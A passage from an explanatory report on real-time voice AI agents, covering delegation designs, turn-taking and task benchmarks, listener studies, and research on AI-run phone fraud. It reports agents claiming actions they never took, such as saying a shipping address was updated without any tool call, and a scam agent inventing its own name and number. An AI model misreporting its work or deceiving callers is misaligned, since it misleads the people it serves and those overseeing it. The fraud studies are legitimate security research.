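The model also produces a transcript of the caller that resembles a cascade's text log, but a separate branch writes it from the shared audio features, and the language model never reads it. The transcript could therefore show one amount while the model acted on another. A reviewer could not use it to trace a mishearing, as they could with a cascade's log, and would have to infer what the model understood from its reply or tool call.

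### Handing hard questions to a stronger model

A small, fast voice model can keep a conversation going while a slower, stronger model handles reasoning and actions. OpenAI used this design, called delegation, in GPT-Live, which it released in ChatGPT on July 8, 2026. According to OpenAI, the full-duplex voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, it passes the task to another model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and brings the result into the conversation when it is ready.

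Kyutai had tried a similar idea in April with MoshiRAG, which has a text model help Moshi with difficult questions. OpenAI applied the idea at a larger scale, since more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features.

The stronger model made a large difference on hard questions. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find facts, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and the previous mode 0.7%. OpenAI ran these tests itself against its own older product, and they measure answer quality, not how long the caller waits. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, detailed design or training data.

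OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1 on September 10 and added support for phone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Developers can choose the background model, including one from another company. In OpenAI's sample code, the developer's software receives the conversation's context, asks the background model for an answer in two short spoken sentences, and sends the text back with a label that links it to the original request. GPT-Live-1 then works the answer into its speech.

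The voice model costs $0.05 a minute, so a ten-minute call costs 50 cents plus the background model's charges. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists limits of 25 to 500 simultaneous sessions, depending on the customer's usage tier. In November, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1.1 to developers at the same price. The company says the new version recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

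A full-duplex model with delegation can still be slow, as GPT-Live's long waits in Popoca Moran and colleagues' freight tests showed. Delegation also fails when the weaker voice model mistakes a hard question for an easy one and answers it without passing it to the stronger model.

### Starting an answer before the stronger model has seen the question

Most delegating agents fill the wait for the stronger model with small talk or a holding phrase. In *RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026), the fast model begins the answer instead. It drafts the first five words, which take about two seconds to say, and the stronger model continues the sentence from there.

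When the fast model detects the end of the caller's turn, it splits into two copies. One keeps listening for interruptions and can stop playback at once. The other ignores new sound and writes the five words as fast as it can. Without the split, the model would write one token every 160 ms, so five words would take at least 800 ms. A small checking network then scores the draft. If the score is high enough, the words go to the synthesiser. Otherwise the agent discards them and waits for the stronger model. Meanwhile, a recogniser transcribes the caller's turn and passes it to the stronger model, which also receives the five words if the agent has used them.

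On 2,000 real voice recordings, with GPT-4.1 as the stronger model, the checker accepted 70.7% of the drafts. An accepted draft was ready in about 69 ms, and a rejected one meant a wait of about 748 ms, so

average delay = 0.707 × 69 + 0.293 × 748 ≈ 268 ms,

close to the 269 ms that Mai and Liang measured. GPT-4.1 alone averaged 748 ms. All these times exclude turn detection, speech synthesis and the network, so a caller would wait longer. The slowest tenth of replies improved much less, from 823 to 655 ms, because most of them came from rejected drafts.

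The quality of the answers barely changed. A language model acting as judge found noticeable problems in 10.9% of RelayS2S's replies, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4.1 alone and 56% for the fast model alone. When the team switched off the checker and used every draft, the figure rose to 14.3%.

The opening has to be long enough to cover the time GPT-4.1 needs to produce its first words. With a three-word opening, the agent fell silent mid-sentence in 27.5% of the replies that used a draft, compared with 1.9% for five words and 0.5% for seven. But longer openings give the weak model more chances to be wrong, and the checker rejected more of them.

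The checker also lets some errors through. Human reviewers judged that 5.4% of accepted openings did not make sense in context. GPT-4.1 had instructions to correct such errors aloud, for example with "wait, I mean", and it produced an acceptable reply in 63% of these cases. That left about 2% of all accepted openings without an acceptable reply. The judge read the replies as text, and the team did not ask listeners how the corrections sounded.

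Even a successful correction comes after the caller has heard the mistake. Someone who asks whether a treatment is covered and hears "Yes, your plan covers that" may have moved on or hung up before the correction arrives. Mai and Liang advise against using the system for medical, legal or mental health conversations without further safeguards, such as a stricter checker or a rule limiting the fast model to openings with no substance.

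## How well do current systems hold a live conversation?

An agent can reply quickly and still interrupt a caller who has paused to think, stop talking whenever the caller says "mhm", or promise a refund that it never issues. Researchers mostly test timing with recorded clips and usefulness with simulated customers. Only a few tests use live callers.

### Speed against patience

Researchers usually measure timing with Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of tests from National Taiwan University and its partners. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan et al., 2026) extended the tests from single exchanges to whole conversations, and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) added tool use.

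| Version | What the system hears | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Single recorded turns | How it handles pauses, finished turns, backchannels and interruptions |
| 1.5 | Somebody speaking while it talks | Whether it tells apart an interruption, a backchannel, a remark to another person and background speech |
| 2 | An automated examiner, over several turns | Timing, following instructions, and handling corrections, references and unsafe requests |
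| 3 | Recorded requests with "um", pauses and changes of mind | Timing and correct use of tools |

Version 1.0 gives separate take-over rates for finished turns and for pauses. A system that never stopped talking would take 100% of finished turns, and a silent one would wait through 100% of pauses, so neither score means much alone. Subtracting one take-over rate from the other is more informative:

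separation = finished turns taken − pauses in which it took the turn.

A system with a separation of zero responds to a pause exactly as it does to the end of a turn. The table applies this measure to the version 1.0 results that Chang and colleagues published for their converted models and six others, with the models ordered by speed.

| System | Mean delay (s) | Finished turns taken (%) | Pauses it waited through (%) | Separation (points) |
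|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze-Omni | 0.288 | 34.5 | 69.4 | 3.9 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.346 | 99.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 80 ms chunks | 0.521 | 99.2 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| NemotronLabs VoiceChat | 0.584 | 91.6 | 60.2 | 51.8 |
| Moshi | 0.615 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni 2-D2, 100 ms chunks | 0.746 | 100 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2, 1,040 ms chunks | 1.38 | 100 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 1.92 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 66.8 |
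| BayLing-Duplex | 5.57 | 85.7 | 72.2 | 57.9 |

The five fastest systems all have a separation below 52 points, while the four slowest are all above 57. The fast version of Qwen3-Omni responds to nearly every finished turn, but it would usually interrupt a caller who paused to look for a booking reference.

Part of the reason may be that a model that decides more often whether to speak has more chances to speak at the wrong time. In a one-second pause, a model that decides every 80 ms has 12 chances to do this, while one that decides every 1,040 ms has about one. If each decision carried an independent 5% risk of error, the first model would stay quiet through 54% of such pauses (0.95¹²) and the second through 95%.

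The trade-off doesn't always hold. The converted LLaMA-Omni 2 has the best separation in the table, with a delay of three-quarters of a second. But it scored 34.7 out of 100 on VoiceBench, which tests answer quality, compared with 70.1 for the fast Qwen3-Omni. So far, it has been hard to get good timing and good answers from the same open model.

Commercial models appear to have solved turn-taking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* combines pause, turn-taking, interruption and backchannel cases from versions 1.0 and 1.5 into one score, and most current commercial models score above 90%. A September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 voice model scored 30.3%, while the later Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%.

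That score can mislead. StepAudio 3 Realtime leads with 98.9%, but it takes 8.83 seconds to start answering the firm's reasoning questions. PersonaPlex scores 91.0%, even though Chang and colleagues found that it talked through two-thirds of their synthetic pauses. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 beat its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-2.1, by 30 points on Full-Duplex-Bench, but on Artificial Analysis' version the two are within a few points. Each group picks its own cases from the benchmark, and OpenAI attributes much of its gain to faster turn-taking, so a score means little unless you know who ran the test. Artificial Analysis dropped the measure from its overall index in August 2026 and replaced it with task success.

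### The same models in longer conversations

Testing on isolated clips can also understate a model's ability. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on recordings of real English and Japanese conversations, with and without the preceding two minutes of talk. Moshi's separation was only 2.5 points on isolated turns but rose to 54 when it received the earlier conversation from both speakers. PersonaPlex barely changed (62 to 67), and a Japanese version of Moshi got worse (47 to 27). Moshi's score of zero for patience in the table above therefore reflects the test as much as the model. Fukuda and colleagues add that the original benchmark can count speech from before a pause as taking the turn, which makes a talkative model look faster and less patient.

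The results also suggest that developers can make a model respond faster without making it talk over more pauses. In English chat, with only the caller's side of the history, ordinary Moshi responded to 73% of finished turns, with a mean delay of 1.60 seconds. A version with further reinforcement learning responded to 96%, with a mean delay of 0.58 seconds. Both started talking during 25.5% of pauses. But the extra training didn't help the model handle backchannels such as "mhm". It stopped talking 1.25 seconds after a backchannel, about as quickly as after a real interruption (1.12 seconds). PersonaPlex kept talking for 4.07 seconds after a backchannel and 2.06 seconds after an interruption, which is closer to what a person does.

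A system can have a good average delay and still time individual replies poorly. Fukuda and colleagues compared the timing of each reply with when the person in the recording had answered. The fast version of Moshi was off by 1.47 seconds on average, sometimes early and sometimes late. No model had an average error below 1.4 seconds in English chat.

The Japanese models had more trouble telling a pause from the end of a turn. One started speaking after 84% of finished turns but also during 69% of pauses, while the other did so after 32% of finished turns and during 23% of pauses. The English and Japanese recordings came from different collections, so language may not be the only cause.

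Version 2 of Full-Duplex-Bench tests how well a system handles a conversation over several turns. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime acts as the examiner. In one example, it plays a diner who wants a table, adds a party size, leaves a phone number and asks for confirmation. It moves to the next goal only when the system has met the current one. A second model, from Google, then grades the recording from 1 to 5. Lin, Kuan and colleagues tested three systems this way, and all three got worse as the conversation went on. Timing declined slowly, while instruction-following often dropped quickly and rarely returned to its starting level.

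The examiner's pace made a large difference to weaker models. Moshi scored 2.76 for tracking references such as "the one near the park" when the examiner spoke quickly and interrupted, and 3.84 when the examiner was slower and more passive. GPT-Realtime scored above 3.9 at either pace, but its examiner was another copy of the same model. The automatic grades for timing correlated only moderately with human grades (0.61).

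### Getting something done on the call

τ-Voice, from the software company Sierra and Princeton University, tests whether an agent solves the caller's problem. It takes 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms from an existing text benchmark. Each has one correct outcome, and the software checks whether the company's database ends up in that state. Agents can fail by choosing the wrong flight, breaking a refund policy or never getting past the identity check.

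*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text customer with a simulated caller. The simulation advances in 200 ms steps, and both sides can speak during each one. In the "clean" condition, the caller has an American accent, doesn't interrupt and speaks over a clear phone line. The "realistic" condition adds varied accents, street noise, lost audio, coughs, interruptions, backchannels and remarks to other people.

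GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, but three commercial voice models from late 2025 and early 2026 did much worse. In the table, delay is the average of the time to reply and the time to stop when interrupted, and responsiveness is the average of how often the model did each. Selectivity is the share of backchannels, coughs and side remarks that the model correctly ignored. The last four columns are for realistic calls.

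| Model | Tasks done, clean (%) | Tasks done, realistic (%) | Delay (s) | Responsiveness (%) | Interruptions per 100 caller turns | Selectivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49 | 35 | 0.90 | 100 | 14 | 6 |
| Google Gemini Live 2.5 | 31 | 26 | 1.14 | 69 | 21 | 54 |
| xAI Grok Voice Agent | 51 | 38 | 1.15 | 83 | 84 | 57 |

No model was good at both responding when it should and ignoring distractions. OpenAI's model responded to nearly everything, including almost every cough and "mm-hmm". Google's ignored about half the distractions but also missed many moments when it should have acted.

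Ray and colleagues added the complications one at a time to the retail tasks. Accents lowered scores by an average of 10 percentage points, interruptions and other turn-taking behavior by 7, and noise by 4. The drops varied widely between providers. For example, accents lowered xAI's score by 18 points and Google's by one. All the accents were synthetic, so the gaps might differ with real speakers.

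Bad timing was rarely the direct cause of failure. Two people reviewed 91 failed calls and traced most of the failures to the agent's reasoning or to misheard words. The most common obstacle was the identity check, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. Some agents also reported work they had not done, such as one that told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool.

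The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it acts, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*. That closed most of the gap with the best text models, which score 85%.

The newest results use a second version of the test, with 150 tasks, a stronger model as the caller and only two caller voices. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns that its scores are not comparable with the first version's. GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the tasks when it delegated to GPT-6 Astra and 59.3% when it delegated to a model called Sol on a lower reasoning setting, so the strength of the model it delegates to clearly matters. OpenAI claimed first place when it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, but Artificial Analysis now lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8% and Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%. GPT-Live-1 ran with extra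 instructions and a different caller setting, so the half-point gap between it and Gemini is not meaningful.

The simulated callers speak clean synthetic English underneath the added effects. Lin, Chen and colleagues instead recorded 100 requests from 12 native and non-native speakers, using ordinary microphones. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-Realtime, made exactly the right tool calls in 60% of cases. When the speaker changed their mind mid-sentence ("to New York, actually, wait, make that Boston"), its success rate was 59%, compared with 18% for a cascade built on Whisper.

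Replies to these requests were slow for conversation. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, but it took an average of 4.25 seconds to give the actual answer, even though the simulated tools responded instantly. It also did not reply to 22 of the 100 requests. Ultravox, an open model, opened 88% of its replies with a filler such as "let me check on that", which can shorten the silence, but it started speaking before the person had finished in 48% of cases.

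### Tests with people on the line

In Artificial Analysis' Speech Agent Arena, paid participants complete the same task with two unnamed systems in separate live conversations and choose the one they prefer. The 35 scenarios include booking a dental check-up, ordering pizza within a budget and asking about a pool's opening hours. Fifteen require a tool call, and a language model checks whether the agent made the right one.

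The firm converts the choices into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

This table lists recent systems from the firm's leaderboard.

| System | τ-Voice tasks done (%) | Live tasks done (%) | Preference rating | Time to first audio (s) |
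|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8 | 93.0 | 1,051 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0 | 90.8 | 949 | 0.39 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5 | 88.3 | 984 | 1.34 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6 | 94.8 | 1,062 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol | 59.3 | 90.2 | 1,001 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1 | 94.6 | 1,063 | 1.18 |

Every system in the table did what live callers asked about nine times in ten. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 95% of the live tasks but only 30% of τ-Voice's, which involve policies, several steps and difficult customers. Current systems can handle most ordinary bookings, and they differ mainly in how well they handle complicated service calls.

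Responding quickly helps a system's ratings, but less than the first results suggested. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), faster systems generally had higher ratings in August. The most popular system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on its lowest reasoning setting, completed only 74.6% of its tasks, and some of its calls sounded successful when the final action had failed. In the newer results, the link between speed and popularity is less clear, and so is the gap between popularity and reliability. Gemini 4 Live starts speaking in a third of the time that Gemini 3.8 Live takes, but the ratings imply that people would prefer Gemini 3.8 Live about 66% of the time. Grok Voice 3.0 is among both the most liked and the most reliable systems.

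Agora, a company that sells real-time audio networks, measured the delay of ChatGPT's voice modes on an iPhone for *OpenAI Didn’t Publish GPT-Live’s Latency. So We Measured It* (2026). Engineers played recorded speech to the phone through an artificial mouth and timed the replies from the sound waves, with 30 trials per condition. GPT-Live took about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound, only 205 ms less than the previous mode, but its timing was far more consistent. The slowest tenth of the old mode's replies took over 2.3 seconds, while GPT-Live's slowest tenth began only 104 ms above its median. These timings count holding phrases as replies, so the answer to a hard question would arrive later. They are also a poor guide to calls that use tools, where GPT-Live kept listeners waiting 2.4 seconds in the freight tests.

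GPT-Live took 1.4 seconds to stop when interrupted, about half a second longer than the previous mode, but it was better at ignoring background speech. None of 30 bursts of background speech stopped it, while 20 stopped the previous mode and all 30 stopped the original one. GPT-Live also had a new fault. In a noisy room where nobody was speaking to it, it answered background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second periods.

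The new mode also slowed down less on a bad connection. When the engineers dropped 10% of the outgoing data, GPT-Live's delay grew by 314 ms, compared with 2,448 ms for the previous mode. They tested one phone in one place during the product's first week, using the ChatGPT app over the internet rather than a telephone call.

### Whether anyone would take it for a person

*Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Turing test for speech-to-speech systems. Twenty-eight volunteers held short conversations with nine systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Chinese products. In an online game, listeners then heard recordings and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments.

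Listeners judged the nine systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for recordings of two people in English and 70% in Chinese. By the study's standard, a system that listeners could not tell from a person should reach about 50%, and all nine fell well short of that.

This result provides almost no evidence about turn-taking. Li and colleagues evened out the pauses between speakers so that network delays would not reveal which speakers were machines. They also removed many human conversations with interruptions, because the systems could not yet produce interruptions, and discarded conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI. The listeners heard finished recordings of 20 to 60 seconds and never spoke to the systems. They therefore had mostly the voice and the choice of words to judge by. The systems date from 2025 or earlier.

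The study shows how listeners can recognize a machine when its timing doesn't reveal it. Listeners rated the systems close to human for memory, logic and pronunciation, but marked them down for regular rhythm, misplaced stress, missing hesitations and breaths, and a flat or overly agreeable manner. Scripted conversations read by synthetic voices fooled more people than most of the live systems did, so voice quality was only part of the problem.

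Listeners most familiar with AI judged correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. But all of them knew they were listening for a machine, unlike someone answering an ordinary phone call.

### Words without tone

In a live conversation, people also convey meaning through how they speak. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four commercial voice models on calls in which the caller's words and voice conflicted. In one, the model played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call to someone who insisted that everything was fine while crying. In another, it played a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer with a frightened customer. In the third, it recruited volunteers, and the caller agreed in a mocking voice.

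All four models acted on what the speakers said, not how they sounded. They ended the emergency call with the crying caller in all 20 runs, approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20, and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time.

GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, but they did not use that information when making decisions. The fourth model, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, often misjudged the emotion as well.

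Instructions helped in one scenario. When the prompt told the models not to approve a transfer based only on the caller's words if the caller sounded distressed or coerced, they escalated the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs and still approved most of the calm customer's transfers. A milder instruction to pay attention to the voice made GPT-Realtime-2 equally suspicious of frightened and calm customers. Neither instruction helped much with the crying caller. The voices were synthetic and each condition had only five runs, but five human listeners heard the intended emotion in every clip, and the models' decisions barely varied.

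Human ratings are consistent with this. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents a benchmark from the voice company Hume that includes 48,000 human ratings of speech-to-speech systems. Some systems recognised emotion well, while others relied mainly on the words and missed tone, pace and hesitation. Those systems would treat a hesitant "…yes…" to a question about a suspicious payment the same as a confident one. People hear a late or wavering yes as a possible no, so an agent that misses the hesitation can reply at the right moment and still misunderstand the caller.

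### How much of the threshold is met

In the best conditions, voice agents respond within the human range. In June 2026, Google's strongest reasoning voice model took 2.98 seconds to start speaking, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Gemini 4 Live now takes 0.39 seconds. A phone delay of 100 ms each way would bring that to about 0.6 seconds, just under the 0.7 seconds at which people begin to hear a silence as a refusal. But the 0.39 seconds is a laboratory figure for producing audio, and on a real call the agent may need more time to confirm that the caller has finished. Agents are slower when measured on real phones. GPT-Live takes about 1.1 seconds to make its first sound in the ChatGPT app, and the agent platforms that OpenBenchmarks called in August took 1.3 to 1.7 seconds. Tool calls lengthen the wait.

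The best commercial systems usually reply when the caller has finished speaking and stop talking when interrupted. They are less reliable at staying quiet when the caller pauses for a long time mid-turn, gives a backchannel such as "mm-hm", or speaks to someone else. Most open models handle long pauses poorly. The evidence is strongest for English and for callers whose speech the system recognises well.

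Current voice agents are good enough for everyday use on short calls with a clear purpose and a cooperative person on the other end. The Arena's participants talked to the agents live, said what they wanted in their own words and got it around 90% of the time. The agents took longer to reply than a person would, but the calls still worked. On long service calls with rules to apply, the best agent on Artificial Analysis' list still fails about one time in six, and most fail more often.

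These studies do not test whether current agents can pass for human on a live call. The only Turing test among them removed the timing, used older systems and played recordings to people who were listening for a machine. The Arena's participants were paid to stay on the line.

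## Can voice agents carry out phone fraud, and does speed matter to it?

Voice phishing is fraud in which a caller talks the victim into giving up information or money. It is harder for a voice agent than making a booking, because the person on the other end has good reason to refuse and can hang up. Researchers have run two experiments in which an agent held the conversation live, and two more in which people judged recordings. The experiments show that agents can do much of what a phone fraudster does, at least with volunteers. They are weak evidence about speed, because none of them varied the response gap alone.

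### A victim who believes everything

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested only whether an agent could carry out the practical steps of a scam while it talked. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a web browser and had it attempt five common scams, such as getting into an email account, moving money out of a bank account and collecting a gift card while posing as a tax official. They simulated the calls, with a victim who believed whatever the agent said. They ran each scam five times on real websites and checked whether the intended result had happened, for example whether the money had left the account.

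The agents succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36%. The rate was 60% for the email account, 40% for a social media account and for a cryptocurrency transfer, and 20% for the bank transfer and the gift card. These rates are very rough, since one success in five tries is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

In many of the scams, most failures came from transcription errors, such as a misheard username or password. The bank transfer, however, was difficult because the agent had to navigate a complicated website. The one successful transfer took 26 actions and about three minutes.

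Today's agents would presumably do better, though they still struggle with names and spelled-out codes. But as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment left out the hard part of fraud, which is getting a stranger to believe the caller. A victim who believes everything will also wait through any pause, so the results don't show whether delay matters.

### 720 calls to people playing a part

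Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues in Lisbon also tested persuasion in *Sounds Vishy* (2025). They built a cascade called ViKing from commercial services and had it phone 240 people recruited online.

For ethical reasons, the participants guarded invented secrets instead of their own. Each played a secretary at a fictitious company and had a page of company details, some public and some sensitive. Each took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two of the calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed an address. In the other, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. The team read the transcript of that call and counted it as a success if the participant had given the secret away.

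Four groups of 60 people received different amounts of warning beforehand. The table shows how many in each group disclosed the information, out of 20 people for each target.

| Warning | Phone number | Social Security number | Password | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to be professional | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Told not to give sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
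| Also given examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Also shown a video saying that fraudsters had targeted the company by phone | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Of the 240 people, 124 (52%) disclosed the secret. Warnings cut the rate by more than half, but a third of the people given the strongest warning still disclosed it. Age, gender, education and profession made no significant difference. The team ran the four groups one after another and did not assign people to them at random, so differences between the recruits could explain part of the decline, but probably not all of a drop this large.

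Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague. The other seven gave false information or ran into a bug.

The rates do not carry over to real life, as Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge. Someone paid to play a helpful secretary loses nothing by reading out an invented number. The participants had also agreed in advance to take part in studies that might deceive them, and all of them spoke English as their main language. The agent's ability to hold an unscripted conversation does carry over, including its ability to respond to questions it had not prepared for. When asked for its full name or phone number, it made them up. The commercial services used for each fraudulent call cost about 39 cents.

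The team also hired a professional "ethical hacker", who breaks into organisations with their permission, to make the Social Security call to 20 people given the strongest warning. The hacker succeeded with 10 of them, compared with 8 of 20 for ViKing. Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional, but 20 people per caller are too few to establish that. The result is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 40 percentage points in the hacker's favour to about 20 in ViKing's.

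### What the participants noticed about timing

ViKing was slow. In a quarter of the calls, it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply. According to Telnyx, that is around the point at which callers assume the line has dropped. ViKing also stopped listening while it spoke, so nobody could interrupt it.

After the calls, the team told participants they had been talking to an AI and asked about the experience. Of the participants, 53% said they had noticed or been bothered by frequent or occasional lags, 37% reported rare or very rare lags, and 10% reported none. When asked what had made them suspect an AI, 21% chose slow replies, fewer than chose an unnatural voice (28%) or a lack of emotion (24%). In the open comments, several people asked for quicker replies, and one suggested that the agent say "mhmm" while the other person was talking.

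Replying too soon was the only timing fault that the team could link to failure. To keep its delay down, ViKing treated fairly short pauses as the end of a turn. People tend to pause while spelling out a password or reading a long number, and ViKing often cut in and treated the fragment as the whole answer. This happened in 45 of the 720 calls, 15 of them fraudulent. In the password scenario, calls with spelled-out words failed significantly more often. Other participants complained that the agent started talking at any pause, even when they were looking something up.

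Impatience therefore costs a fraudulent agent the exact values it is calling to get.

### Judging recordings

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls so they could include more people. They surveyed 4,100 US adults and interviewed 12 people in more depth. Each participant heard one recording of a scam call or read one transcript, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The recordings came from human speakers and six voice systems, including Google's Gemini and OpenAI's voice mode.

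Across five types of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure. This share was highest, at 36%, for a call that used a cloned voice to imitate a relative in distress.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than any other rating, including how human the voice sounded. They rated some synthetic voices, especially Sesame's, about as highly as human ones. The link between persuasiveness and compliance is a correlation, and compliance could partly explain the ratings, since people who have decided to go along with a request tend to call it persuasive. But the link fits the ViKing results, where people disclosed information to callers they found somewhat unnatural.

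The survey measured what people expected to do. Someone listening to a recording at home is under no pressure and may overestimate their own caution, which would make the 16.5% too low as a guide to real calls. It is also easy to say yes to a request when doing so has no consequences, which could make the figure too high. It is not comparable with ViKing's 52%, which came from live calls about invented secrets. The survey also cannot show whether speed matters, because people listening to a recording do not experience a response gap.

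Heiding and colleagues locate the present danger in cheap automation, not in superhuman persuasion, and their cost estimates bear on forecasts of misuse.

Participants were also suspicious of human and AI voices alike and had trouble telling them apart. They recognised about 70% of the AI voices as AI, but they took most of the human speakers for AI too, correctly identifying them as human only 24 to 46% of the time.

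*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found similar confusion. Its 22 listeners heard 16 openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Synthetic voices read half of them and people read the other half, from the same four texts. Listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human clips for synthetic.

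Many listeners said they had relied on pauses and filler words, but these could not have helped, because the researchers had written the same ones into the text for both the human and synthetic speakers. These pauses were all within a turn, and the study had none between turns. The below-chance score also suggests that the listeners' cues misled them about these particular voices. The study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so a different four might have produced a quite different score.

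Both studies tested polished recordings, which are easier to make convincing than live speech. Listeners were much harder to fool in the Turing test of speech-to-speech systems, where the recordings came from live conversations with the machines.

### What criminals are known to use

Reports of "AI voice scams" often mix up three kinds of call: a human fraudster using software to sound like somebody else, a software-generated message played to whoever picks up, and an agent that listens and answers on its own. Only the third depends on automatic turn-taking, and there is much less evidence of it.

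It is well established that organised criminals use voice cloning. Euronews' *Greece* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Greek police broke up a gang that cloned the voices of its victims' relatives, and that police estimated its proceeds at more than €1 million. Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reports that the gang's members had assigned roles and that police arrested two of them. The case is evidence that a cloned voice helps to defraud people, but not that a voice agent held the conversation.

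A Spanish case comes a little closer. The security company Group-IB describes a phishing kit, a ready-made set of tools for stealing bank logins, that could also call victims on demand, using an AI voice to pose as their bank and request security codes. Spanish authorities attribute millions of euros in losses to the group behind the kit, but the calls were only one of its methods. A system can play a generated message requesting a code without processing the reply, so this case does not prove autonomous conversation either.

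The closest thing to proof that voice agents can carry out phone fraud is CallFlow, which Group-IB found while investigating Balonx Sistema, a phishing kit aimed at customers of Mexican banks. CallFlow is meant to replace human callers, using a language model and a synthetic voice to hold the whole conversation as a bank employee. Group-IB saw campaigns set up for several banks and a list of phone numbers to call. The security-training company KnowBe4 summarised the finding in early September in *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026).

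Group-IB counts more than 1,100 people whose details the wider kit has harvested since October 2025, but it does not link any of them to the AI calls. It also says most victims could not tell the AI from a human operator, but it describes no test of this and gives no response times. CallFlow transcribes victims' speech with Whisper, which does not stream, so its replies may well be slow.

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes another criminal product, ATHR, which emails victims a phone number and connects those who call it to a human operator or an AI agent. The dashboard showed 243 interactions when Abnormal AI captured it. The company does not attribute any victims or losses specifically to the AI agent.

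Group-IB and Abnormal AI both sell protection against this kind of attack, so they have an interest in making it sound serious. Their evidence that criminals build and sell autonomous callers is still good, because it consists of the products themselves. Neither company shows how often the callers succeed.

Crime statistics do not fill that gap. The FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2025 is the first to have a separate section on AI. It lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI and $893 million in losses from them, according to the news site PPC Land. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI losses and that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) lists $30 million for business email fraud and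 $19 million for romance scams.

Calls that used a cloned voice to fake a relative's emergency accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI losses. Yet this type of scam had the highest compliance in Heiding and colleagues' survey. Both findings can be right, because a scam that works well on the people it reaches may still reach few people or take less from each. Families may also report such losses less often.

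None of these categories records whether the caller was a person or an AI. They depend on what victims noticed and chose to report, and someone who spoke to a convincing AI agent would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI's figures therefore neither confirm nor rule out large-scale autonomous calling.

### Does the response gap itself change what people do?

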